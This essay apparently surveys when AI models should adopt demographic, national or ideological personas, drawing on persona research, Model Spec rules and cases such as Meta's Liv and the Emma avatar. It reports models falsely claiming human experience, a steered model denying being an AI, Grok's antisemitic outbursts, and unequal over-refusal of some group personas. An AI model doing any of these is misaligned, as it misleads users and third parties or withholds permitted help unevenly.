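# When AI systems should adopt or refuse demographic and national personas

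## What it means for an AI system to speak as a member of a group

A persona is an identity that someone instructs an AI model to speak as, such as a pirate or a detective from a novel, with traits, a history and a voice. A group persona is defined by membership of an ethnic, national or ideological group, such as a Black man, a Polish citizen, a conservative or a socialist. People ask for group personas to practise a language, write fiction, rehearse a debate or simulate a survey, and sometimes to campaign under a false identity. People disagree about whether a model should adopt these personas, and their disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of what happens inside the model when it does.

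### How persona instructions work

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this several hundred times for a reply of three hundred words.

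A persona instruction is text placed before the model's response. Often the business that builds a product on the model writes it, as part of standing instructions that precede the user's first message and are normally hidden from the user. A user can also type one in the middle of a conversation. It can be very short. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing systems, gives the example "You are a mathematician". The prompts in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) contain lines such as "You grew up and live in India", and the experiment changes one line at a time while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. None of this involves retraining the model. The sentence about India is part of the preceding text, w₁ … wₙ, for every later token and shifts the odds on all of them, from spelling to food to opinions about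 marriage.

A one-sentence persona instruction can have such a large effect because of how developers train these models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a large body of text. To predict how a forum argument continues, it needs some representation of the people arguing, including their goals, tempers and writing styles. It therefore becomes able to simulate many characters. Post-training then refines one of them, the helpful Assistant, into the default. On this account, a persona instruction moves the model from its default to another of these characters. Chen and colleagues describe the source of demographic characters as "statistical stereotypes" in the model.

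Instructions control only loosely which persona a model adopts. In July 2025 the Grok bot on the social network X posted antisemitic messages for about sixteen hours and called itself MechaHitler. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change that had added instructions such as not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* suggests that someone may have wanted to offset a left-leaning tendency and got "a cartoonishly evil persona rather than a mainstream conservative one". Feedback probably made the problem worse, because a model's earlier output influences what it writes next. One reply out of character makes another more likely, and over a long conversation a persona can drift far from the instruction that set it up.

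An instruction to speak as a member of a group cannot give a model the life it describes. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A model generates answers that fit its earlier answers without ever picking an object, so if the player regenerates the final reply, it will sometimes name a different one. The same should happen if a model playing a Turkish grandmother is asked where she married. It will name a town, but because there was no wedding, a regenerated reply may name another town that fits the conversation equally well.

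Shanahan and colleagues go further and hold that no authentic voice lies behind the roles. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the model has some agency of its own behind the Assistant. The disagreement matters little for group personas because, on either account, a model that speaks as someone who grew up in Izmir did not have that childhood.

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compares models' accuracy on questions about the Igbo, a people of south-eastern Nigeria, with and without ten different personas. One small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, gained 8.1 to 12.8 percentage points with every persona, and the most with the professor persona. The paper attributes these gains to the persona prompting the model to answer more carefully, not to "actual lived cultural knowledge". Two other models were less accurate with a persona.

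A persona reliably adds detail, some of it invented. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) built tasks from real users' role-play logs and gave them to eight models with and without a persona. With a persona, the models produced deeper expert content but also more unsupported specifics about the real world, and strict instruction-following fell by 17 to 30 points in every model.

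### Describing, voicing and claiming

"Speaking as a member of a group" covers three acts that are easy to run together. Take Polish farmers and imported grain.

A model can describe what members of a group tend to think, as in "Many Polish farmers object to cheap grain imports." That sentence is about the farmers, and a survey could disprove it.

An AI system can voice a character who belongs to the group: "'They truck in cheap grain and expect me to smile,' said Marek, pulling off his boots." The reader knows that Marek is a character.

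An AI system can also make a membership claim to someone who may believe it. A membership claim is a first-person statement that the speaker belongs to a group or has lived its experience, such as "As a Polish farmer, I have watched cheap grain ruin my neighbours."

The opinion about grain hardly changes from one sentence to the next, but how much the listener has to take on trust about the speaker does. Whether a sentence is voicing or a membership claim depends on its context as well as its wording. "As a Polish farmer" is voicing when it appears in a novel, and Marek's complaint becomes a membership claim once somebody posts it on a farming forum under the name Marek. Whether the claim is true depends on who makes it. It is true if a real Polish farmer has a model draft his post and then publishes it as his own, but always false if the model is the speaker.

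A model can give different answers when asked to speak as a Jordanian than when asked what a Jordanian would say. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference on four models, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, and thirteen countries. One prompt told the model to answer as if it were a person from the country, and another asked it to predict how such a person would answer. The paper measured how much each prompt narrowed the gap between the model's answers and those of real respondents, which started between 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-5.4, prediction narrowed the gap by 0.073 and role-play by 0.031. Prediction also did better for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, by smaller margins, while the two prompts tied at 0.019 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These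 effects are modest, and the largest closed about a fifth of the gap.

Wedgwood and colleagues also tried telling the model that the user came from the country. That prompt does not create a persona, because it changes only who the model is speaking to.

Models sometimes claim group membership without being asked. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues attribute such claims to the model building its Assistant partly out of the humans in its training text. A first-person statement from a model is therefore poor evidence about the speaker, and listeners can allow for this only if they know that a model is speaking.

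An AI playing a persona will often acknowledge that it is an AI when asked directly. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of how models represent their default character, Llama 3.3 70B was asked, while playing an engineer, whether it was a large language model. It confirmed that it was and added that it was also an engineer. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity to push it away from the Assistant character, it replied, "No, I am not a large language model." Anthropic rules out such denials in its constitution for Claude, which requires the model to "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", even when it is playing a character (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*).

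### Ethnic, national and ideological groups

Technically, all group personas work the same way. Chen and colleagues classify ethnic groups with occupations and personality types because a one-line prompt can set up any of them. The groups differ in what it takes for a person to belong to them.

Ethnicity is mostly ascribed, meaning that people get it from their parents and from how others classify them. Nobody acquires it by study or by adopting a belief. Much of what people say as members of an ethnic group is therefore testimony about their own experience. "As a Black man, I get followed around shops" carries weight because the speaker is describing what has happened to him. A model can repeat what many Black men have written about being followed, but it has not experienced this itself.

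Nationality is a legal and political status that a state confers, documents prove, and people can gain or lose during their lives. Citizens can usually vote, so someone who says "I am a Polish citizen" in an argument about a Polish election is telling the listener that they have a say in the result and will live under it. Many national words are also ethnic ones. "Turkish" can refer to citizenship or ancestry. "Nigerian" includes Igbo, Yoruba, Hausa and many other peoples, so a model instructed to be Nigerian is left to choose among them.

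An ideology is a set of views, so anyone can argue for it, including people who reject it. Debating societies depend on this. A case for lower taxes, or for public ownership of the railways, is as strong from a model as from a believer, because the listener can examine the reasons. A person can become a conservative or a socialist by changing their mind, but can't become Black or a Polish citizen that way.

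Speakers also use their personal history in an ideological group to gain credibility. "I have voted Republican for forty years, and even I am finished with this senator" and "I have been a socialist since I was sixteen, and even I can't support this bill" are both membership claims. In each case the speaker asks to be believed partly because of a biography, which a model doesn't have. An ideological persona therefore has two separable parts, the argument and the credential, and the same standard applies to the credential whether the persona is on the right or the left.

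Real requests mix different kinds of groups. A prompt might ask for a simulated voter who is a Mexican-American Democrat from Texas, which combines ethnicity, nationality and party.

### The parties, and five requests

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, distinguishes the developer, a business or person who builds a product on the model and writes its standing instructions, from the user, who types to it. When their instructions conflict, the developer's take precedence. Users may not know that the developer's instructions exist, and a model running inside someone else's product cannot determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer. OpenAI announced on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that it had reorganised the document around five values. Mowshowitz (2026) compared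 the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this order of authority "fundamentally unchanged". Anthropic makes the same distinction and calls developers "operators".

Group personas also involve a third-party audience, people who read or hear a model's words without having asked for them, such as forum members or voters. They give the model no instructions and usually have no chance to ask it a sincere question, and the model cannot see them.

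Five requests will serve as test cases.

- A language learner wants to chat with a Turkish grandmother. The learner writes the instruction and is the only person who reads the replies.
- A student wants a committed conservative, and then a committed socialist, to debate. The student needs good arguments from both and could do without the biographies.
- A company wants a health chatbot that says it is Nigerian. The developer writes that line, and the patients who use the chatbot may never see it.
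- A user wants a forum post that begins "As a Black man". The readers are a third-party audience. The user may be a Black man who wants help with his prose, or may not be, and the request looks the same either way.
- A researcher wants 500 simulated voters. This is already an established technique: *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes researchers who build "digital twins" of survey respondents from demographic attributes and have a model answer in their place. The researcher knows that no voter is speaking. People who later read the results may be less clear about it.

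### Four views

There are four competing views on when a model should agree to speak as a member of a group. The first is that a model should adopt any group persona a developer or user asks for, within the limits that govern its other work. The second is that a model may describe a group's views but should never speak as one of its members. The third, which is more permissive than the second, is that a model may adopt the persona as long as everyone who hears it knows they are listening to an AI. The fourth is that the decision should depend on the purpose, and a model should refuse when the aim is to influence a group's politics through a speaker who seems to be a member.

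## The case for adopting the persona when asked

Supporters of the permissive view argue that a model that will play a pirate or a detective should also play a Polish citizen, a Black man, a socialist or a conservative. In their view, a persona's membership of a group gives no extra reason to refuse. They don't think a persona should make otherwise unacceptable content acceptable, so a model that wouldn't write a threat in its ordinary voice shouldn't write one as a Turkish grandmother either. They base their case on particular uses, the user's right to choose, and the inconsistency of models' past refusals.

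### Fiction and rehearsal

Most characters in fiction belong to groups, and it shows in how they talk. Suppose a novelist is writing about a family who run a corner shop in Bradford, and the grandfather, who came from Pakistan in 1963, is furious that his granddaughter wants to sell it. A model limited to description could write "Many men of his generation saw the shop as proof that the move had been worth it." That is useful background, but to write the scene she needs the old man to say something unfair at the dinner table, in his own words, and she will judge whether it is believable.

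The same need arises with political characters. A novel about a strike is better if the factory owner and the shop steward both believe they are right, and a model that could voice only one of them would write propaganda. Neither character misleads readers about who is speaking.

Rehearsal is a separate use, and it requires more of the persona. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a student who hears opposing arguments only from his own teachers will not feel their force, and must hear them from people who believe them. A model doesn't believe the arguments it presents, but it can present them without attaching a refutation to every point, which was much of Mill's complaint about teachers.

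Arguments alone may be enough for practising a debate, but someone preparing for a hard conversation usually needs a persona with a biography too. A young socialist who is about to tell his conservative father that he has joined a tenants' union can expect to hear "I've worked since I was fifteen and nobody gave me a thing." A conservative daughter of socialist parents can expect to hear what the union did for her grandfather. These are appeals to personal history, and practice helps people find an answer before they hear them from someone who matters. A persona without that history would leave out the hardest part of the conversation. A caricature would be poor practice too, so the value of rehearsal depends on how well the model portrays the group.

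### Simulated respondents

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2023) presents the research argument for adopting personas. Argyle and colleagues turned the records of real participants in American surveys into short first-person backstories giving each person's race, sex, age, party and similar facts. GPT-3 then continued the text, for instance by stating how that person had voted. The answers resembled those of the matching human groups closely enough that Argyle and colleagues proposed using such "silicon samples" to try out questions and hypotheses before paying human respondents.

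Those backstories are group personas, and the method fails if a model won't adopt some of them. If the model answers as white Republicans but declines to answer as Black Democrats, the sample has the same defect as a telephone poll in which one group never picks up the phone.

Later results are mixed. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models a large set of personas and compared how the personas' attitudes were related with how attitudes were related among 184 human annotators. In six models, the personas matched the human pattern more closely than randomly assigned attitudes did. For example, greater altruism was associated with less racist belief both among the humans and in those six models.

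The personas mostly failed to reproduce finer patterns in human responses. People who scored high on racist belief tended to rate tweets aimed at Black people as less offensive, and tweets written in African-American English as more offensive. In most of the models, personas reacted to the two kinds of tweet in much the same way. This is acceptable for piloting a questionnaire, because the human responses that follow will correct it, but nothing corrects it if a researcher publishes the simulation as the finding.

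Wedgwood and colleagues found that prediction did at least as well as role-play in all four models they tested, which also weakens the argument. Where a researcher can ask for a prediction instead, simulation is a weaker reason for allowing personas than it seemed in 2023.

### The user's choice

Deception requires someone to end up with a false belief. A language learner who asks an AI system to play a Turkish grandmother, and then reads that the grandmother married in Izmir, doesn't believe the wedding happened, because the learner asked for the persona.

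Shanahan and colleagues offer a theoretical basis for this common-sense point. If the Assistant is itself a role, then asking the model to play a grandmother replaces one role with another, and no sincere speaker is being dishonest. Marks and colleagues complicate this by treating the Assistant as more than one role among many. Users rely on it for facts, so replacing it matters more than replacing a pirate with a detective. But the Assistant also seems to remain available during ordinary roleplay, since a model will often still admit to being an AI if asked.

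Supporters also object to a model judging its user's reasons. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) appeals to human autonomy and intellectual freedom, and argues against the company adjudicating morality. The October 2026 version of the Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, describes a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" as undermining human agency and "risking paternalism or worse". The forum post beginning "As a Black man" illustrates the objection. If the user is a Black man who wants help with his prose, a refusal implies that he may be lying about his race or that he shouldn't mention it.

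The argument from choice is strong when an adult writes the instruction and is the only reader. Even then, the user may not know everything that changes with the persona. In tests by Luz de Araujo and Roth, personas changed how often models answered factual questions correctly. Averaged over three sets of questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy differed by 20.77 percentage points between its best persona, an atheist, and its worst, a fascist. For GPT-4 the difference was only 4.58 points, so the problem may shrink as models improve. Still, a learner who asks a model to play a Turkish grandmother has not agreed to a less reliable answer when she asks it about a drug interaction.

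A user's age also limits what they can consent to. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the Spec has required models since December 2025 to refuse sexualised or violent immersive roleplay with users aged 13 to 17. An update in August 2026 clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers. These restrictions depend on the user's age and what happens in the scene, and would apply equally to a Polish character and a Nigerian one, so they are consistent with the permissive view.

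### OpenAI's rules on roleplay and viewpoints

OpenAI's Model Spec puts much of this view into practice by ranking instructions. Root-level rules rank highest, and nobody in a conversation can override them. Rules that only OpenAI can change rank next, followed by the developer's instructions and then the user's. Guidelines rank lowest, and hints from context can override them. In an example from the October 2025 version, a user who asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate implicitly sets aside the guideline against swearing. OpenAI said it placed as many instructions as possible at the guideline level to avoid being paternalistic.

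The Spec has had a rule on presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum since at least February 2025, when Mowshowitz listed it among the user-level defaults in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Only an explicit request can override a default at that level, which makes this rule slightly harder to override than the one on swearing. Developers can also set a viewpoint, and the October 2025 version gave the example of a bot told to oppose affirmative action, the practice of giving weight to race or sex in admissions or hiring.

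The current version, of 29 October 2026, keeps the main permission. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective, but it should not infer that request from what it thinks they want to hear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports the same rule and adds that most other rules also remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz's comparison of the two versions found that context still overrides guidelines, so the mechanism behind the pirate example remains in place.

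The rule against inferring a user's viewpoint matters for ideological personas because, under the new Spec, the model should also use past chats and memories. A user whose history suggests they are a socialist should get the same objective answer about rent control as one whose history suggests they are a conservative. If either user then asks for a partisan persona, the model should adopt it.

An ideological persona defined only by a viewpoint gives the bot a position to argue. If the developer of the bot that opposes affirmative action adds "You are an Asian-American father whose son was turned down by Harvard", or the developer of a bot that defends the policy adds "You are a Black surgeon who got her start through affirmative action", the bot can also claim personal experience as a credential. Permission to take a side doesn't settle whether the bot may claim that biography, which also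 involves OpenAI's separate honesty rule.

The argument from consent is weakest for personas written by developers. Patients using the "Nigerian" health chatbot never asked for a persona. OpenAI justified giving developers broad latitude partly by trusting that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". That is reasonable for restrictions, which users notice and resent, but patients who haven't detected a false identity can't respond to it by switching to another service. A defender of the chatbot therefore needs another argument, such as that patients would welcome the persona if they knew about it, which is easiest to check by telling them.

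The rules also describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which is not always how they do behave. OpenAI said with the October 2026 release that its models did not yet fully follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a suite of tests that measure how closely models follow it, on which the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s.

### Unequal refusals

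A model that sometimes refuses group personas has to separate the requests it should refuse from those it should accept, and there is evidence that models once did this badly. Luz de Araujo and Roth tested 162 personas in twelve categories, including race, sexuality, religion, ideology and named political figures. Each prompt began with "You are a" and the persona, followed by a factual question, an attitude questionnaire or a request to rate a tweet. For comparison, they ran thirty versions of "a helpful assistant", which should all have produced the same behaviour. They then searched the answers for the wording of refusals.

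The first test was whether refusals were arbitrary, meaning that models treated near-synonyms differently. Gemma 7B, a small Google model, refused 28.73% of the time as a "black person" and 3.00% as an "african-american person". On the attitude questionnaires, GPT-4 was five times as likely to refuse the first wording as the second, and three times as likely to refuse "homosexual person" as "gay person". Some of those questionnaires measured racist beliefs, which might explain a general reluctance to answer questions about race, but can't explain why refusals depended on which of two labels the prompt used.

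GPT-4 was also inconsistent about politicians. It refused to answer the attitude questions 22.82% of the time as Rosa Luxemburg, the revolutionary socialist, and 97.85% of the time as Jörg Haider, the Austrian far-right leader. It said it couldn't respond as Haider "or any other real person", although Luxemburg was also a real person.

Refusal rates also differed between groups. In five of the seven models, "black person" was the most refused racial persona. Its refusal rate averaged 9.02%, compared with 4.31% for "white person", the second most refused. If the average weights all seven models equally, Gemma's very high rate accounts for about four of those nine percentage points, so the typical gap was smaller than the difference between the averages. "Straight person" was the least refused sexuality in six models, and "homosexual person" was the most refused in four.

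Some models refused to adopt the persona of a gay person on the grounds that an AI has no gender or personal experiences. That reason, if valid, would also rule out the persona of a straight person. Luz de Araujo and Roth also cite earlier work by Gupta and colleagues in which a model expressed a stereotype by refusing a task in the persona's voice, apologising that "as a physically-disabled person, I am unable to perform mathematical calculations".

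Refusal rates also differed by ideology, averaging 10.53% for a fascist persona and 3.85% for a nationalist one, the next highest. Luz de Araujo and Roth call such gaps arguably desirable, since some personas are more likely to lead to harmful text. That reasoning justifies a gap only if it reflects a difference in likely harm. A developer who wants a model to be cautious about fascist personas for this reason should want equal caution about Stalinist ones, and no added caution about ordinary conservative or socialist ones.

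These figures are old, since all seven models date from early 2024 or before. Most of the tasks were also multiple-choice questions or rating scales, which are very different from a novelist's request for dialogue. Even then, the models usually complied, refusing to be Adolf Hitler only 12.09% of the time on average. Newer experiments, such as the one by Wedgwood and colleagues, suggest that current models will usually take on a national persona, but they don't measure whether models refuse personas from some groups more often than others.

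A repeat of the 2024 study would also need a better way to detect reluctance. OpenAI says that in September 2025 the Spec replaced its old refusal style with "safe completion", in which a model gives what help it can near a safety boundary. A search for stock apologies would miss a model that agrees to write the Black character but makes him blander than the white one.

The 2024 results show that case-by-case reluctance can affect minorities most, and supporters of the permissive view take this as a reason to stop refusing. But a model that refused every group persona would also treat the groups equally, so the finding alone supports consistency. It favours adoption only when combined with the arguments that personas are useful and that users are entitled to ask for them.

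### People who did not ask

The main objection is that the user's consent doesn't cover the people the persona portrays or others who may later read its words.

Supporters answer the objection about permission by pointing to fiction. Novelists don't get permission from Pakistani shopkeepers before writing about one, and a rule requiring it would make realist novels almost impossible to write. No one can give permission on behalf of a whole group, and its members disagree about how they want to be portrayed. Supporters argue that a bad portrayal should be criticized for its specific faults, such as a slur or a stock villain, which a model can avoid while still playing the part. Refusing to speak in the first person wouldn't protect the group either, because a generalization like "Many Turkish grandmothers are superstitious" does at least as much damage as one superstitious grandmother in a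 story.

One weakness of the comparison with novelists is scale. Different novelists write different grandmothers, but OpenAI describes its systems as interacting with hundreds of millions of users. If a single model gives most of them roughly the same Turkish grandmother, it could shape how people imagine Turkish women in a way that no single book does. If the portrayals turn out to be narrow, the natural remedy on the permissive view is to improve them.

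Adopting a persona is harder to defend when other people will read the text later, as with the forum post, than when the

 conversation can stay private, as the learner's can. Supporters reply that whoever publishes the text takes responsibility for it, as they would if they had used a speechwriter or a word processor, and that the model can't tell an honest user from an impostor. A refusal would certainly burden the honest user, while the impostor could type "As a Black man" himself and have the model write the rest.

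That reply works reasonably well for one post by one person. It works much less well for a user who asks for two hundred posts from two hundred Black men, because no honest user is two hundred people, and writing the posts without the model would be slow. The current Spec gives a model grounds to notice this because, according to Newsroom America, the model should account for the foreseeable consequences of its actions and attend to the circumstances of those affected. OpenAI also has a separate rule about political targeting. A supporter of the permissive view can accept all of this as part of "the limits that govern its other work". The model would then decline the two hundred posts because of their effect on the forum's readers, but would still play any one of those men for a novelist.

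## The case for refusing to speak as a group member

Supporters of refusal wouldn't let a model play even one of those men. They accept that a model may report what Black men have written about policing and quote them at length, but they think it should not say "I" as if it were one of them. Three independent arguments support this position, and each would rule out a different set of personas.

### Experience offered as evidence

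When a patient writes, "As a Black woman, I have found that doctors don't believe me about pain," a reader who has never met her can still learn something, because she is presumably writing from memory of how doctors treated her. If they had believed her, she would probably have written something else.

An honest Black patient's report that a doctor dismissed her pain is evidence because she is more likely to make it if such dismissals are common than if they are rare. A model instructed to speak as a Black woman will say much the same thing because its training text contains many such reports. The model has never been a patient, so its statement adds almost nothing for a reader who already knows what women have written on the subject. A reader who mistakes it for a new case counts the earlier reports twice.

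One objection is that people can learn from speakers who lack the relevant experience or even the relevant belief. In *Learning from Words* (2008), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a schoolteacher who privately rejects evolution but teaches it accurately from good sources, so her pupils come to know things she doesn't believe. Similarly, a model can pass on knowledge about how hospitals treat Black women. But Lackey's teacher passes on general claims that other people have established. If she told the class that she had dug up an early human skull herself, she would be giving them false evidence, even if everything else she said about human origins was correct. The objection shows that a model can usefully describe a group, but not that it should claim to belong to one.

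A health chatbot with a Nigerian persona can mislead patients by inventing personal experience. If a patient asks whether some malaria tablets are safe, the chatbot might reply, "I took these in Lagos and felt fine." That false claim may reassure the patient more than a statement that most people tolerate the drug.

Sellers already use this kind of claim. The Verge's *AI grifters are creating fake Black people to sell Shein junk* describes Aliyah, an apparently AI-generated Black woman on TikTok who weeps over the belt buckles she says she makes by hand. In on-screen text that begins "Even as a black woman", she asks white women to keep watching and save her business. Almost everything that might persuade a buyer is a claim about her life. The article puts the price at $40 for a $9 buckle.

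The testimony argument doesn't apply to fiction, since nobody cites a character in a novel as a witness. It does apply to some private conversations in which the user knows that the speaker is an AI. Suppose a manager asks a model to answer as a Black employee and tell him honestly what his office is like to work in. He may come away feeling that he has asked a Black colleague, even though he hasn't asked anyone. A description of what Black employees report in surveys would serve him better, because he could at least ask which surveys it came from.

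The argument also doesn't apply when the user is describing his own experience. If a Black man wants help with a post about being followed around a shop, the model can ask him what happened and write that down instead of inventing an incident. This takes an honest user a minute. An impostor can still lie, but he has to make up the story himself.

### Speaking for others

Someone who speaks for a group accurately can still do harm by taking the place of its members. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Linda Alcoff (1991) asked whether it is ever valid to speak for people "who are unlike me or who are less privileged than me". One of her opening examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native writers asked Cameron to move over. Their objection,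 which did not depend on whether her accounts were accurate, was that her books were making it harder for theirs to find readers, and Cameron agreed to the request.

Alcoff makes two arguments against speaking for others. First, a speaker's social position affects how listeners interpret the words and how readily they believe them, so speakers can't treat it as irrelevant. Second, when privileged people speak for people with less power, they often reinforce the imbalance, even if they mean well, because the audience keeps listening to the privileged.

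Both parts apply to AI personas, with some changes. A magazine editor who can generate a plausible column by "a Nigerian nurse" in ten seconds has less reason to find a real one. Readers of Cameron's books could find out that she was white and take that into account. A model has no ethnicity, but its developer has commercial interests and its training text has gaps, and the nurse's byline hides both.

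Alcoff nevertheless rejects the rule that people should speak only for themselves. She argues that nobody can follow it, because what people say about their own lives also shapes how others see people like them. The rule would also leave those who can't get a hearing with nobody to speak for them, and people can use it to avoid criticism, since someone who speaks only for herself is hard to prove wrong. Alcoff's counterexample is Rigoberta Menchú, a Maya woman from Guatemala who spoke for many Indigenous communities besides her own in her 1983 memoir and drew foreign attention to the army's massacres.

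The later dispute over that memoir shows how speaking for others differs from testimony. In 1999 the anthropologist David Stoll argued that Menchú had not witnessed some of the events she described as an eyewitness, including her brother's death. The army had killed her brother, and many readers thought she still had the right to speak for the victims. Others felt misled, because she had said she was there. A model that speaks as a massacre survivor has neither Menchú's losses nor her standing in the community.

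Alcoff's essay is difficult to use in support of refusal. She doubts that anyone can cleanly separate speaking for a group from speaking about it, since any description of other people also represents them and may represent them badly. The case for refusal depends on that distinction. A model that won't play a Turkish grandmother but will explain what Turkish grandmothers think is still representing them, with the added authority of an encyclopedia. Alcoff also suspects that silence can be self-protective, which applies to companies too, since they may prefer a refusal to an answer that embarrasses them publicly.

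Instead of a ban, she proposes that speakers examine why they want to speak, consider how their position affects what they say, remain accountable for it, and look at the likely effects on the people concerned. A persona for language practice, such as a Turkish grandmother who offers tea and complains about the bus, easily meets these standards in most conversations because she doesn't speak for anyone else. The same persona is harder to justify when she explains what Turkish women want from the headscarf laws, because she is then speaking for a group.

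Accountability is the hardest of these conditions for a model to meet. The Native writers could find Cameron at a book fair and tell her what was wrong. When a model plays a Turkish grandmother in a million private conversations, no Turkish woman hears them all, so nobody can object to a pattern that runs through them, and only the developer can look for one.

### Digital blackface

In nineteenth-century minstrel shows, white American performers wore blackface and made money from caricatures of Black people. Critics adapted the term to "digital blackface," at first mostly for white people who borrowed Black images and slang online. They now also apply it to companies that profit from a Black persona built without Black people. Capitol Records faced this criticism in 2022 over FN Meka, a virtual rapper, and dropped the act within days of announcing the deal.

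Meta's character Liv is the best-known chatbot case. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had given a set of AI characters their own social media accounts, and Liv's profile described a proud Black queer mother of two. In the comic *Off Script*, Taylor (2026) counts 28 of these "regular person" chatbots and says most users didn't know about them. People noticed them around the start of January 2025, and Karen Attiah, then a Washington Post columnist, asked Liv about the racial and gender diversity of its creators. Liv answered that the team of twelve was "predominantly white, cisgender, and male" and included ten white men. When Attiah pressed the point, Liv agreed that the absence of Black creators was a glaring omission.

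Meta removed the accounts that month. In the explanation Taylor reproduces, it said it was removing them to fix a bug that had stopped people from blocking the characters. It didn't concede that creating a Black character had been a mistake.

Liv's answer is weak evidence about who built it, though many readers took it as a confession. A chatbot has no staff list unless someone puts one in its prompt, and models tend to invent details like precise headcounts. The testimony argument applies to Liv's account of its makers as much as to its account of motherhood. The criticism of Meta doesn't depend on the headcount, though. The company had put a fictional Black mother among real users' accounts, and when a Black journalist asked who was behind her, the character gave an unreliable answer.

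The AI influencers of 2026 are a cruder case. In March, Al-Akhras's BBC report *AI videos of sexualised black women removed from TikTok after BBC investigation* described 60 accounts, mostly on Instagram, that showed AI-generated Black women and led viewers to paid sexual content. The accounts didn't label the images as AI-generated, although the sites they linked to did. Some gave the women unnaturally dark skin, and several posts included lines such as "loves white men". One account took videos from Riya Ulan, a model based in Malaysia with a light or olive complexion, and put an artificial Black woman's face on her body. When a follower hoped the woman wasn't AI, the account replied, "LoL ofc not". The account gained three million followers within weeks, and one of the altered videos had more than 35 million views on TikTok and 173 million on Instagram, about 47 times as many as Ulan's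 original post.

TikTok banned 20 accounts after the BBC sent it examples. Meta said it was investigating, and nine Instagram accounts that the BBC had been tracking disappeared. Glamour UK followed with a second investigation in June. Black Enterprise's *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women* relays Glamour UK's account of Josephine, a 21-year-old creator in Sierra Leone, who found an AI-generated Black woman repeating a dance she had posted nearly four years earlier. The copy had far more views than hers. Both platforms said they had removed accounts that broke their rules.

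These cases help quantify Alcoff's worry about displacement. Houda Fonone, a Moroccan model who campaigns for more authentic portrayals of Black women, told the BBC that an artificial image was replacing "our stories and real-life experiences". Jeremy Carrasco, a researcher on the investigation, pointed out that an avatar faces no social consequences. A white performer in blackface could face them, because the performer had to appear on stage in person.

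TikTok cited rules against stolen likenesses, sexual services and missing labels. Someone could in principle obey all of them and still use an invented Black woman persona for profit, so we can't infer from the removals whether the platforms think that would be wrong.

Emma is a better test because its maker did get consent. Nuance Labs, a Seattle company founded by three former Apple researchers, had raised $50 million by September 2026 (Schlosser, 2026, *Seattle’s Nuance Labs raises $50M to give AI models human expression*). On 9 November it released Emma, a video avatar with the face and voice of a Black woman that reacts while the user is still talking. The face belongs to Courtney Goffney, a 29-year-old actress and dancer from California. She told Skinner (2026), in *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral*, that she auditioned for the part and was happy to have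 taken it. The company paid her. It says it considered more than two hundred performers and that Goffney chose the name Emma.

Critics called Emma digital blackface within days. Jalloh (2026), in *Emma AI and Digital Blackface*, accepts that the actress consented but asks who took part in the company's decision to make Emma's listening, reacting face a Black woman's. Courquet-Lesaulnier (2026), in *Emma AI Is Creepy as Hell. People Keep Talking to it Anyway*, connects Emma to the mammy, the stereotype of a Black servant who soothes white people and tolerates whatever they say to her. She also quotes the critic Rebecca Carroll, who called the wish for "the semblance of an exchange with a Black woman" weird and gross. Goffney likes the way Emma pushes back when users are rude.

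Nuance Labs has said little that bears on this. In its launch post, *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026), the company describes the actress as a collaborator and promises that Emma will never claim to be human. That promise addresses concerns about deception, but the post predates the criticism. A week after the launch, Jalloh wrote that the company still hadn't explained who made the decision. Newsweek later asked for comment, and Skinner's article contains no response.

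Emma also avoids speaking as a Black woman in the way the testimony argument forbids. Goffney asked the company to restrict the avatar's discussion of topics including race, politics and religion. In a video that Courquet-Lesaulnier quotes, she said that Emma is clearly Black but "is not going to talk about that with you". A rule against membership claims would therefore barely change Emma. Some critics may even think the restriction makes things worse, since users get a Black woman's company without hearing anything she might think about being Black.

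### Novelists, defaults and community-made personas

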